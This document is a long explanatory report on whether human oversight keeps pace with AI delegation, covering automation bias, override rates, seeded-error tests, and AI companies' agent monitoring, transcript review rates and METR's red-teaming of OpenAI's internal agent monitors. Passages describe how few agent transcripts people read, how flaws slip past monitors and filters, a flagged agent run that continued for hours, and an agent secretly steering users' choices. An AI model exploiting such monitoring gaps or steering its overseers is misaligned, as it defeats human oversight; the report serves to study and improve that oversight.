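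AI can also supply the reasons for a decision people have already made. At the demonstration, Gemini produced a sample document that resembled a proposed rule but appeared to lack the regulatory text. The presenter reportedly dismissed most of what goes into the introductions to rules as "word salad". Agencies use those introductions to explain their decisions, and US law requires rules to rest on reasoned decision-making. *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) reports mounting concern that AI could make agency decisions harder to explain and defend.

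There is less evidence about decisions on individual cases. According to Brookings, the Social Security Administration listed 17 AI uses that support service delivery and benefits processing, but this category could include both recommending awards and sorting mail. The handling of public records requests is better documented. *Trump Admin Is Reportedly Giving FOIA Requests an AI Makeover* (Yildirim, 2026), citing a Washington Post investigation, reports that several US agencies are adopting AI to automate redactions. Each redaction is a small decision about what a citizen may know, so if officials approve redactions in bulk, the software will in practice make most of those decisions.

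To find out who determined a rule, an investigator could trace each of its main provisions (who it covers, the thresholds, the deadlines and the penalties) back through the drafts. If a provision first appeared in AI output, the investigator would then check whether an official considered any alternative. If nobody did, AI probably determined that provision, even if an official later rewrote every sentence.

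Such a search depends on agencies keeping their drafts and exchanges with AI. In August 2026 the US National Archives advised that AI use for "personal convenience" is exempt from record-keeping rules (Will, 2026, *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*). If agencies interpret that phrase broadly, they could lose the conversations in which officials asked AI what to do.

### Can people still understand the laws they pass?

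Legislative complexity, the proxy Kulveit and colleagues proposed, can mislead if researchers measure it by length. A two-page bill that amends forty other laws may be much harder to follow than a twenty-page bill with worked examples.

AI makes readability a less reliable proxy because it can produce text that is easy to read but legally wrong. A bill might use "household" in its everyday sense when the law it amends defines the word differently, and still get a high readability score. Lawyers in the House of Representatives' drafting office now spend longer fixing AI-drafted bills than they would spend writing them from scratch, according to The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws*. Repair time may be a better indicator than bill length because it measures how much work experts must do before a bill means what its sponsors intended.

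The office also received 72% more requests in 2025 than in 2023, according to Gizmodo's *'It's Absolutely Terrifying': AI Is Reportedly Slopping Up the Bills in Congress*. Both years were the first of a new Congress, so the electoral cycle probably doesn't explain the increase, but a change of president might account for some of it.

AI can also help people understand complicated laws. Monique Priestley, a state legislator in Vermont, uses it to summarise legislation and write explanations for the public, according to Transformer's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* If the summaries are accurate, laws could become more complex while legislators understand them better.

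One direct test would be to give legislators' staff twenty hypothetical cases and ask what a bill would do in each. One group would have only the bill's text, and a similar group would also have its usual AI tools. Experienced drafting lawyers would supply the correct answers. Suppose the group without AI averages 14 correct answers on this year's bills and 9 on bills written three years later, while the group with AI goes from 16 to 17. Staff would then understand bills slightly better than before when they used AI, but they would get most cases wrong without it, so they would have trouble noticing if the AI explained a bill incorrectly.

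## Do human checks still catch mistakes?

An AI company's usage logs can record each time a person approves, rejects or interrupts what an AI agent is doing. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with Claude, many of them in Claude Code, an agent that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action unless the user chose otherwise, so its logs show how people's supervision changes as they get used to an agent.

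### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Users who had run fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without any approvals in about 20% of them. For users with 750 sessions behind them, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more. They stopped Claude in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts.)

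Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users check every command beforehand, so they rarely have a reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something looks wrong. The reasons for interrupting partly support this. In 32% of cases, users were supplying missing technical context or corrections. But people can interrupt without having checked anything when Claude is slow, stuck or doing too much (17% of cases), or when they already have enough help to carry on alone (7%).

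The same numbers could come from worse supervision. Suppose a session has 20 turns and 200 actions, four of them harmful. A new user reviews all 200 actions, refuses three of the harmful ones and interrupts one turn. An experienced user approves everything automatically and interrupts two turns, stopping one harmful action. The interruption rate doubles from 5% to 10%, but three harmful actions go through instead of one. If the two interruptions had stopped all four, supervision would have improved, but the published rates would be the same because they don't show which actions were mistakes.

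Experienced users may have trusted the agent from the start, since people who reach 750 sessions liked it enough to keep using it. They may also take on harder projects than new users do, and these need more correction. The study covers one company's products over a few months, and Claude itself classified the reasons for interruptions. Most Claude Code users are developing software and can run a program to see if it works, but a caseworker has no such quick test for a benefits decision.

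The study also looked at businesses and developers who connect Claude to their own software. People were involved in 87% of Claude's actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. The true shares are probably lower, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for many subscribers. In this mode, an automated check replaces most permission requests. If someone repeated the study now and found a further rise in sessions without human approval, the rise could reflect the new default more than growing trust.

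Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) cites users' approval of 97% of permission requests as one reason for the change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", where people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Yet users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. They seem more willing to object to a plan than to one of dozens of routine commands, and an objection to a plan can change much more of the work. Companies publish such figures voluntarily, and Pistillo and colleagues want AI developers to report on human review to a common standard.

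### What does an override rate mean?

American judges override algorithms far more often than the 3% implied by a 97% approval rate. Many of them see advice from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a formula that uses nine factors to estimate the risk of releasing someone before trial. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews the research on such tools. In the first randomised field trial, with 1,891 cases, judges went against the PSA's advice 30% of the time, but their error rates didn't differ significantly from those in cases where judges never saw the advice.

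An override rate is easier to interpret if we know how often reviewers would have disagreed with the AI without seeing its advice. *Triage Score* (2026) provides this baseline for bail decisions. When judges saw the PSA's advice, they imposed cash bail in 46.1% of cases even though it recommended release without payment. When they didn't see it, the figure was 52.7%. The advice therefore shifted about 7 decisions in 100, and the judges would have made most of the apparent overrides anyway.

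The baseline matters just as much when overrides are rare. Suppose doctors reject 4% of an AI system's recommendations. If doctors who decide before seeing the recommendation disagree with it 5% of the time, the AI changes few of their decisions. If they disagree 25% of the time, it changes about one decision in five.

A baseline measures influence, but it doesn't show whether reviewers catch mistakes. In the table, four hypothetical benefits offices each review 10,000 AI recommendations a month.

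| | Office A | Office B | Office C | Office D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations from the AI | 200 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 200 |
| Mistakes that reviewers corrected | 180 | 180 | 1,350 | 100 |
| Correct recommendations that reviewers made wrong | 20 | 20 | 150 | 1,400 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% | 15% | 15% |
| Share of AI mistakes caught | 90% | 12% | 90% | 50% |
| Wrong decisions after review | 40 | 1,340 | 300 | 1,500 |

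Offices A and B both have an override rate of 2%. Office A has an accurate system and careful reviewers, while office B has a poor system and passive reviewers. Checking the overrides wouldn't reveal the difference, because 90% of them are right in both offices. An auditor would have to check the cases the reviewers approved. In a random sample of 200 approved cases from each office, the auditor would probably find about 27 mistakes at office B and none or one at office A.

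Bail decisions are harder to audit in this way. Records show when a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but not when a judge jails someone who would have stayed out of trouble. *Triage Score* therefore uses statistical methods to estimate what would have happened, since counting only the known mistakes would make detention look safer than it is.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied 62 judges and found that some made better decisions than the algorithm recommended, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. Those judges were less likely to release people whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. Judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although such an address predicts misconduct poorly. An average override rate would mix the two groups.

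Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no sign that judges rely too much on these tools, and in one sentencing study the advice lost influence over time. This is good evidence that people don't always defer to a machine. However, most of the tools are simple statistical formulas, and the judges could still consider the rest of the case. An official who reads only an AI-written summary has less information to challenge it with.

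### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Experimenters can measure it directly by giving people wrong advice and counting how often they follow it.

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a fair or a biased AI system. The professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases and were no more likely to reject it when it came from the biased system. According to the EU Policy Lab (2025), the fair system reduced gender bias, so changing the AI helped even though human oversight hadn't.

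Experts can also correct advice less thoroughly when they are told it came from AI. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts student work with a deliberately wrong score, labelled as coming from either a person or an AI system. When the score was too harsh, the experts' revised scores were 22% further from the correct one under the AI label. For example, a remaining error of 10 points under the human label would be 12.2 points under the AI label. The label made no clear difference when the score was too generous. If caseworkers behave similarly, they would correct wrongful refusals less fully when told the refusals came from AI.

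Military training may help people resist bad advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 young members of the public from nine countries who had attended university. Participants identified an aircraft as friendly or hostile, saw a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. On the easier images, the public followed AI advice to switch to a wrong answer in 9.0% of trials, compared with 3.9% for the cadets.

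Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' training and knowledge of AI made them better at judging when to trust it, but skill at the task seems at least as likely an explanation. In practice rounds, the cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the public 52%, which is close to chance. People who can't tell the aircraft apart have good reason to take advice. Still, cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% against 4.6%), which is a sensible use of that information. The public's rates were almost the same either way.

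The design of the review process also affects how many mistakes people catch. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) had people check AI suggestions in an annotation task, with 2,784 participants according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). When rejecting a suggestion also meant typing in the right value, participants made fewer corrections and accepted more mistakes. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, while bonus payments had no meaningful effect. An office that asks reviewers to explain each rejection but lets them approve with one click similarly discourages them from rejecting anything. The reasons are useful data, and asking for them in a random sample of approvals as well would reduce the imbalance.

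Withholding some of the AI's advice can also help. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this on clinical cases by hiding some of an AI model's predictions. Hiding them reduced the harm from bad advice overall but increased false negatives, in which the reviewer misses a condition the patient has. A hospital considering this would need to know which kind of mistake harms its patients more.

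Laboratory experiments may exaggerate the problem, because participants often have little stake in the answer. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine recruited workers from an online platform that pays by the task, which rewards speed. All four studies that found no bias used experts on tasks that fitted their work. But Gaudeul and colleagues and Goulas and colleagues also tested professionals and found that they corrected mistakes poorly, so expertise alone doesn't solve the problem.

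Training people to use AI may do more than telling them to be careful. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani trial judges to receive a legal AI assistant with training in its use, the assistant with only a general technology course, or the course alone. Having the median share of a district court's judges in the first group corresponded to 1,848 more resolved cases a year, a 6.3% increase. Appeals fell slightly. The specific training moved judges away from open-ended legal questions, whose answers are hard to verify, and towards tasks such as improving a text. The trial didn't measure how many AI mistakes the judges caught, and mistakes that neither side notices don't show up in the appeal rate.

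### Planting mistakes on purpose

Counts of known mistakes can't be used to work out what share of mistakes human checks miss. By July 2026, the researcher Damien Charlotin had identified more than 1,700 legal cases in which generative AI had made things up, according to Axios' *May (A)I approach the bench?* (2026). R Street Institute's *Due Processing* describes two US federal judges who withdrew rulings after litigants pointed out errors such as invented quotations. Nobody knows how many similar errors remain in rulings that no one has checked.

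A seeded-error test solves this by planting known mistakes in normal work. Airports have done this for years, using software that adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag. When a screener reports something suspicious, the software immediately shows whether it had added the object. If it had, the screener checks the image again without the object; otherwise, staff inspect the bag. If the screener misses an added weapon, the software records the miss. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of these tests from 728 screeners at a European airport, where the software added weapons to 2.9% of bag images.

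Clinical laboratories are tested in a similar way, using samples whose contents the organiser already knows. If a sample is labelled as a test, the staff may give it to their best technician or analyse it twice. In a blind test, the sample arrives under an invented patient's name with an ordinary request form. The organiser can then check the whole process, including whether the right result reaches the right doctor.

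Anthropic applied the idea to AI oversight in 2026. A research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew only that they were joining a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

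The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and people caught only six that it missed. Adding the human check would therefore have raised the total to 943, an increase of about half a percentage point. The testers were working in an artificial environment with none of their own files at risk. Users protecting their own projects might do better, though the 97% approval rate suggests that many of them also approve commands without checking them. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in auto mode.

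Replacing these approvals with auto mode may well prevent more damage, but it also delegates the review to AI, so someone has to test the automated reviewer. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, did this by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, the share of those attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%.

In the benefits office, a test might work like this:

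1. Staff collect mistakes the AI has really made, such as leaving a hospital stay out of a summary or using last year's income limit.
2. They copy closed files and change the names. Two experienced caseworkers agree on the right result for each file, and then someone inserts one mistake into the AI's summary or recommendation.
3. They also prepare copies with correct recommendations, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every mistake.
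4. Software sends both kinds of copy to randomly chosen reviewers throughout the year, and prevents any letter or payment from going out.
5. The office records whether the reviewer opened the full file, how long they took, what they decided and whether their reason identified the planted mistake.
6. Analysts divide the number of planted mistakes that reviewers approved by the number they saw. This gives the miss rate, which analysts can also calculate separately for serious mistakes.

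### How many planted mistakes are enough?

A small test can be badly misleading. Suppose reviewers miss 20% of the planted mistakes. The range of true miss rates that fits this result depends on how many mistakes the office planted:

| Mistakes planted | Mistakes missed | Likely range of the true miss rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 8% to 42% |
| 100 | 20 | 13% to 29% |
| 400 | 80 | 16% to 24% |
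| 1,500 | 300 | 18% to 22% |

To plan a test, an office can use the standard formula:

number needed = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ margin²

Here p is the miss rate the office expects, and the margin is how far the estimate may acceptably be from the true rate. For an expected rate of 20% and a margin of 5 percentage points, the sample size is 3.84 × 0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 0.05², or about 246. An office that can't estimate the rate in advance should use 50%, which gives the largest sample size, 385 with the same margin.

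A perfect score on a small sample is also weak evidence that reviewers miss few mistakes. If they catch all 20 planted mistakes, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14%. The office could be 95% confident that the rate was below 1% only if reviewers caught every one of about 300 planted mistakes. It would need to plant about 200 mistakes in each of two years to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the miss rate from 10% to 20% between them.

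A whole office can reach these numbers. If it reviews 5,000 recommendations a month and adds planted mistakes at a rate of 3%, it will get 150 results a month and reach 385 in under three months. But if ten reviewers share the work, each sees only 15 planted mistakes a month.

Buser and colleagues found that each screener had to be shown about 100 fictitious weapons for the scores to reach a reliability of 0.7, the recommended minimum. At that level, 70% of the variation in screeners' scores reflects real differences between them. A reliability of 0.9 took between 357 and 728 fictitious weapons per screener in half a year. A caseworker who gets 15 planted mistakes a month would take nearly seven months to see 100, so a manager shouldn't discipline anyone over a few misses.

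The formula also assumes that the results are independent. If a regulator plants 400 mistakes among ten of an agency's 200 reviewers, the estimate depends heavily on which ten it picked. Giving two mistakes to each of the 200 reviewers would produce a better estimate for the agency.

### When reviewers suspect a test

People who think they are being tested may look harder than usual. Airports can check for this with covert tests, in which auditors try to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners at the airport that Buser and colleagues studied found 79% of these items, a lower rate than they achieved on the fictitious images. Screeners who did well on the fictitious images also tended to do well in the covert tests, so the images are useful for comparing screeners even though they overstate how well screeners detect real items.

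Part of the gap probably arises because some images are too easy to spot. Earlier research found that about a third of them looked unrealistic, and screeners sometimes recognise them. The airport's screeners also got better at finding them over the four years. They may have become more skilled, or they may have learned to recognise the images, since the airport had to replace only a small part of its collection each year. An office that reuses its planted mistakes would find an improvement just as hard to interpret.

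How often the office plants mistakes also matters, because people are worse at spotting things that rarely occur. If real mistakes affect one case in 1,000 and the office plants them in one case in 30, reviewers may become more alert. That's good for applicants during the testing, but once it stops, reviewers may miss a larger share of mistakes than the test measured.

Immediate feedback can also mislead screeners. When an airport system confirms that it hasn't added a fake weapon, the screener may wrongly conclude that the bag is safe. An office could avoid this by giving reviewers their results at the end of each month. It could tell staff that tests happen all year, without saying when. It could then ask them to guess which of last month's files were fake. If they guess much better than chance, the planted files need to be more realistic.

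Walter (2023) argues that nobody should rely on human oversight in a setting where tests show that reviewers fail to prevent harm, even if the law requires a reviewer. The office might then slow the queue, give reviewers the original documents, or stop using AI for the decisions where reviewers miss the most mistakes.

### Losing the ability to check

Reviewers can miss mistakes because they are tired or because they lack the skill to find them. Tiredness can set in quickly. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre, describes a study of airport screeners whose detection rate began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high, first by 2% and then faster. A break can help a tired reviewer, but not one who has lost the skill over several years or never learned it.

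Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automation can make a system harder to oversee, partly because the overseers' own abilities decline. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) recounts this argument and cites randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) on developers learning a new programming library. Using AI weakened the developers' understanding of concepts and their ability to read and debug code, without saving significant time on average.

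Software reviewers have to read and debug code. But these experiments studied people learning something new, so they are better evidence that beginners may fail to acquire a skill than that experts lose one. In the benefits office, the first sign might be that recruits who have never decided a case without AI miss more mistakes than veteran caseworkers do. The average miss rate could stay steady for years, then jump when the veterans retired.

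An office can separate fatigue from loss of skill by recording when in a shift each planted mistake appears. Suppose reviewers miss 15% in the first hour and 30% in the last. If two years later they still miss 15% in the first hour but miss 45% in the last, the likely cause is the workload. If they instead miss 30% in the first hour, they have got worse even when fresh. The office would have to check that the planted mistakes hadn't become harder to spot before blaming a loss of skill.

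A more direct test is to have staff decide a set of files without AI each year and compare their accuracy with earlier results. (Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits" for AI developers, whose staff would have to explain their work without AI's help.) The office should track the same people over time and report new recruits separately, so that turnover doesn't hide changes in ability.

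The office could also test whether practice preserves caseworkers' ability to catch mistakes. Half of them, chosen at random, would spend one day a week deciding cases by hand. If they missed fewer planted mistakes than their colleagues after a year, the office could estimate how much the practice helped and weigh that against the drop in cases processed.

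## What can be learned from AI companies, where delegation has gone furthest?

AI companies have handed more of their work to AI than banks or ministries have. Their staff build the agents and know how to use them, and much of the work is code, which a computer can run and test. By August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time, according to Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research. By November, Claude was writing more than 90% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase.

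These companies have also started publishing figures on delegation that most employers don't collect. Each company chooses what to disclose, but the figures are an early test of measures that a bank or ministry might use.

### What it means for Claude to "lead"

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much AI research AI systems perform, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates computing power. In August 2026, Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February.

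The term comes from a scale by the research group Epoch AI, which runs from level 0 (no AI involvement) to level 5 (full autonomy). At level 3, "AI collaborates", AI does large parts of a task under close direction, and people make the decisions and combine the parts. At level 4, AI leads, "completing most of the task end to end from a high-level ask" in the definition quoted by Bodkin and colleagues, while a person supervises, corrects the course and approves the output. More than 90% of Anthropic's work is at level 3 or above, and Anthropic reports none at level 5.

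The 26% therefore measures delegated work, with a person still approving the result. Bodkin and colleagues point out that the definition doesn't require the approver to understand the work. The approver might have studied every line or, like the official in the benefits office, signed within seconds. Pistillo and colleagues overstate what the rise shows when they say companies are increasingly handing over decisions such as safety assessments and deployment. They acknowledge later in the same paper that people still make the consequential decisions.

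An average also may not reveal that AI runs a project from start to finish. Suppose a company has four research projects with 25 equal tasks each. Claude could reach 26% by leading six or seven tasks in every project, or by leading all 25 in one project and one task in another. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report the level for each type of task and to flag any line of research in which AI leads every task.

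### Counting agents' hours

OpenAI compares how long agents and people work. In November its research organisation used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday, up from 3.1 in September. An agent workday is eight hours of an agent running (Popular AI, 2026, *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*). Ten agents that spent all night on a bad idea would therefore raise the ratio as much as ten that spent the night making a discovery.

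The agents' results vary widely by task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help and succeed at 79% of checks on training runs, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. An hour of agent time could therefore need almost no correction or a great deal.

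Measures of agent work also depend on whether a company counts waiting time. Anthropic has reported that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. At that rate, a company could count a ten-hour session as ten hours of agent work or as about two.

Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, also compare hours, and find that interactive agents worked six times as many hours as Anthropic's employees in August. A more useful finding for measuring oversight is that reading everything their agents produced would take even non-technical employees half the working week.

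This is close to a direct estimate of how much oversight is needed, which is one side of the oversight gap, though not every output is worth reading. Employees have responded by building tools that show them what their agents are doing. These tools save time, but people then depend on another piece of software to decide what to look at.

### Decisions, time, permissions and spending

Chan and colleagues proposed a broader set of metrics in March 2026. They consider three of these the most feasible starting points for companies that want to know how automation affects oversight: AI use in high-stakes decisions, how researchers spend their time, and lists of AI systems' permissions.

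The first of these resembles the share of major decisions that Kulveit and colleagues wanted to track, and it depends just as heavily on which decisions a company lists, such as starting an expensive training run or releasing a model. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that people set research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. Anthropic is considering requiring human approval for certain decisions but hasn't said which. A company could always report that people make all of its high-stakes decisions by removing from the list any decision it hands to AI.

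Records of researchers' time can show whether checking keeps up with output. Suppose a team spends 10 hours a week checking 20 pieces of agent work, or 30 minutes on each. If a year later it spends 15 hours a week checking 90 pieces, its total oversight time has risen, but each piece gets only 10 minutes. OpenAI's November report includes a section on how researchers spend their time, so collecting such data is practical.

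A permission list shows what an agent could do without asking, such as starting experiments, deleting data or changing the software that monitors it. The list is useful even if nothing has gone wrong yet, and comparing old and new lists would show when a company extended an agent's authority. But an agent may hold a permission for a year without using it, so the company would also need to log how often agents use each one.

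Chan and colleagues suggest the capital share of research spending mainly as a measure of how far automation has gone. In simple terms:

capital share = spending on computing and equipment ÷ (spending on computing and equipment + staff costs)

A company that spends $900 million on computing and $100 million on researchers has a capital share of 90%. If it doubles its computing without changing its staff, the share rises to about 95%, and each researcher is responsible for twice as much computing. The researchers may be overseeing the work less closely, or they may be running one larger experiment and watching it just as closely as before. The share can also vary widely within a company. Udinmwen reports that some top researchers run up bills of $23,000 a day for coding agents. For a researcher who earns $4,000 a day, the agents would make up 85% of the combined cost of salary and agents.

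None of these numbers alone would show that oversight is failing, and Chan and colleagues recommend using them together. They would worry, for example, if AI use in high-stakes decisions rose at the same time as defects in AI-generated work. Their most demanding proposal is to trace each known defect back through the process and record how much human and automated review it received. This would come closer to measuring whether checks work, but Bodkin and colleagues point out that it's a lagging indicator, since someone has to discover the defect first.

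### Who does the work, who reviews it and who decides

Pistillo and colleagues treat work, review and decision-making separately, and say delegation has gone furthest in the work itself. AI systems now also do most of the review, but people still make most of the important decisions.

An experiment in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* shows how much people can delegate while keeping a decision that matters. It tested whether a weaker AI model could reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the baseline result and the best one possible. Claude agents closed 97% after 800 hours of combined work. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models, so a near-perfect score wasn't enough to establish whether the method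 would be useful, and someone still had to ask whether the score measured the right thing.

AI review has value too. Anthropic estimates that an automated Claude reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chat site before they reached users. Human reviewers had missed all of these bugs.

For decisions, Pistillo and colleagues propose that companies disclose how much computing power agents can use for experiments at their own discretion, and which decisions only a person may authorise. They also suggest planting flawed proposals among those that agents submit and measuring how many of the flawed ones people reject, because people who formally decide may follow the AI's preference. In one trial that the paper cites, people had an AI agent that was secretly assigned to favour one option, and they chose that option 86% of the time. As with override rates,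 that figure needs a baseline from people who chose without an agent.

Another measure is the time from an agent's action to a human fix. In one OpenAI incident, the monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. If OpenAI had reported only how quickly people review flags, its response would have looked excellent, because most of the delay came after the review began.

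### Fifty transcripts out of 50 to 100 million

The Apollo paper estimates how little agent activity people review at Anthropic, using three figures the company has disclosed. Anthropic's AI monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts (records of an agent's work) a week, which is one or two in every thousand, and people review about 50 a week.

The monitors flag 100,000 transcripts a week. If that is one to two in every thousand, the weekly total is between 50 million and 100 million transcripts. People review 50 of them, or one in every one to two million.

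The estimate assumes that the flag rate and the weekly number of flags describe the same monitoring over a similar period. It covers only Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and all three inputs are rounded. The 50 include only transcripts that go to dedicated safety review, not other oversight such as an engineer reading an agent's code before using it. For OpenAI, Pistillo and colleagues infer that 0.001% to 0.01% of internal coding transcripts were escalated for review. That figure isn't directly comparable, because escalating a transcript is different from a person reading it.

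Low coverage doesn't prove that oversight is weak. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that one person would need 3,500 to 4,500 years to read everything the agents wrote. But a computer verified the proof, so people could know the answer was right without reading all of that text. Most decisions at a bank or ministry have no equivalent check.

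Whether 50 transcripts a week are enough also depends on whether the review is meant to discover problems or to stop every case. Suppose agents produce 75 million transcripts a week, of which 750 show serious misbehaviour. If people read 50 at random each week, they would find a serious case about once in 2,000 weeks. If monitors flag 100,000 transcripts, including 700 of the serious cases, and people read 50 flags at random, they would find one about every three weeks. If software ranks the flags well enough that half of the 50 are serious, they would find 25 every week. They would learn about the problem quickly, but they couldn't rely on this review to stop every case because they would see only 25 of the 750.

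This review depends on how well the software chooses what people see. Anthropic has acknowledged that it didn't extensively test the steps where AI summarises flagged transcripts and people review them. Pistillo and colleagues propose planting known flaws throughout agents' activity and counting how many get past both the monitors and the people. Suppose a company plants 1,000 flaws. The monitors flag 900 (90%), the filtering software passes 630 of those (70%) to people, and the people recognise 567 of those (90%). Together the three layers miss 43% of the flaws, but if the company published only its monitors' score, it would seem to miss 10%.

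The paper's warning about backlogs is less convincing. The paper calculates that 5,000 flags from one incident would take years to clear at 50 a week. At that rate, the 100,000 flags Anthropic already gets each week would take 2,000 weeks to clear. But software dismisses most of them, and a company could assign more reviewers in an emergency (as the paper partly concedes). Tracking how long the most serious flags wait would be more informative than counting all of them.

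### Can anyone explain the work?

A person can review an agent's work without understanding it well enough to notice what is wrong. Comprehension audits, which Bodkin and colleagues proposed in October 2026, would test that understanding directly. Independent auditors would choose a piece of research, such as an experiment or a change to how a company trains its models, and at short notice question the people responsible for it. The meeting might last up to 90 minutes. Staff could use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or answer questions.

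Team members would need to explain the design, how the software behaves and why they made the main choices, and be generally familiar with the results. They wouldn't have to explain why a model behaves as it does at the deepest level, because the whole field lacks that knowledge. The team would be graded together, so each important question would need an adequate answer from at least one member. If the team failed, the company would have to pause any release that depends on the work until the team fixed the gap.

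A small number of audits can uncover a common problem. If teams would fail on a proportion p of the work, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is:

chance of finding a failure = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a failure rate of 25%, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. With a failure rate of 5%, the chance falls to 58%, and the company would need 90 audits to reach 99%. Finding one failure wouldn't show how common the problem is, but it would give the auditors a reason to look further.

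Bodkin and colleagues found evidence that human review is getting thinner in open-source AI projects. They compared code changes from 224 organisations in early 2024 with those in the three quarters up to June 2026. By the later period, human comments per line of code had fallen to 36% of their 2024 level for changes with detectable AI use, and to 46% for other changes. Yet among changes without detected AI use, the share formally reviewed by another person stayed at about 80%. A company that tracked only whether someone had reviewed each change would have missed most of the decline.

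Comments per line may have fallen more because the amount of code grew than because reviewers were careless. The median regular contributor submitted 2.83 times as much code as before. If reviewers had kept writing the same number of comments, the rate per line would have dropped to about 35% of its earlier level, which is close to what happened for AI-assisted changes. The comparison is rough because the comment rates include other contributors too, but it suggests that reviewers may have been commenting about as much as before. Extra lines don't always need extra comments, and AI tools may have fixed simple mistakes before a person looked.

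The AI-assisted changes were also less likely to get a human review, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but this difference disappeared when the researchers gave each contributor equal weight. Accounts that automatically submitted large numbers of changes had a much lower review rate, below 30% in the full data. Even before AI agents were common, it was only about 50%.

No company has yet tried a comprehension audit, so nobody knows whether teams that passed one would release fewer faults. Staff might cram for the meeting, and auditors who depend on the company for access might hesitate to fail anyone. But the audits would measure how much of the research staff can explain, which the companies' own figures leave out. Staff could still explain all of a company's research when Claude leads 60% of it, or very little when Claude leads 20%.

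### What outside reviewers could see

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and their risks, has had unusually deep access to two companies. Its October 2026 report *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* found gaps in how OpenAI monitored its internal agents in July, and OpenAI has since extended the monitoring. In a separate October review, METR thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. However, METR based this judgment mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

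An institution can therefore be safe for now even though its checks are weak. The same is true of a benefits office whose AI only sorts the post. If the office later lets the AI decide claims, its record of few serious mistakes will be poor evidence that its reviewers can catch them.

METR also assessed how far AI had sped up Anthropic's research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so without seeing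 it, readers can't judge whether METR chose the right one. Pistillo and colleagues add that a planned check of how much computing power Anthropic devotes to safety was dropped partway through.

### What a bank or ministry could copy

Some of these measures would be easier to use outside AI companies, because loans and benefit claims are more alike than research projects.

| Measure at an AI company | Version for a bank or ministry | How well it would transfer |
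|---|---|---|
| Agent workdays per human workday | Agent running time per employee hour | Poorly, because running time shows neither results nor authority |
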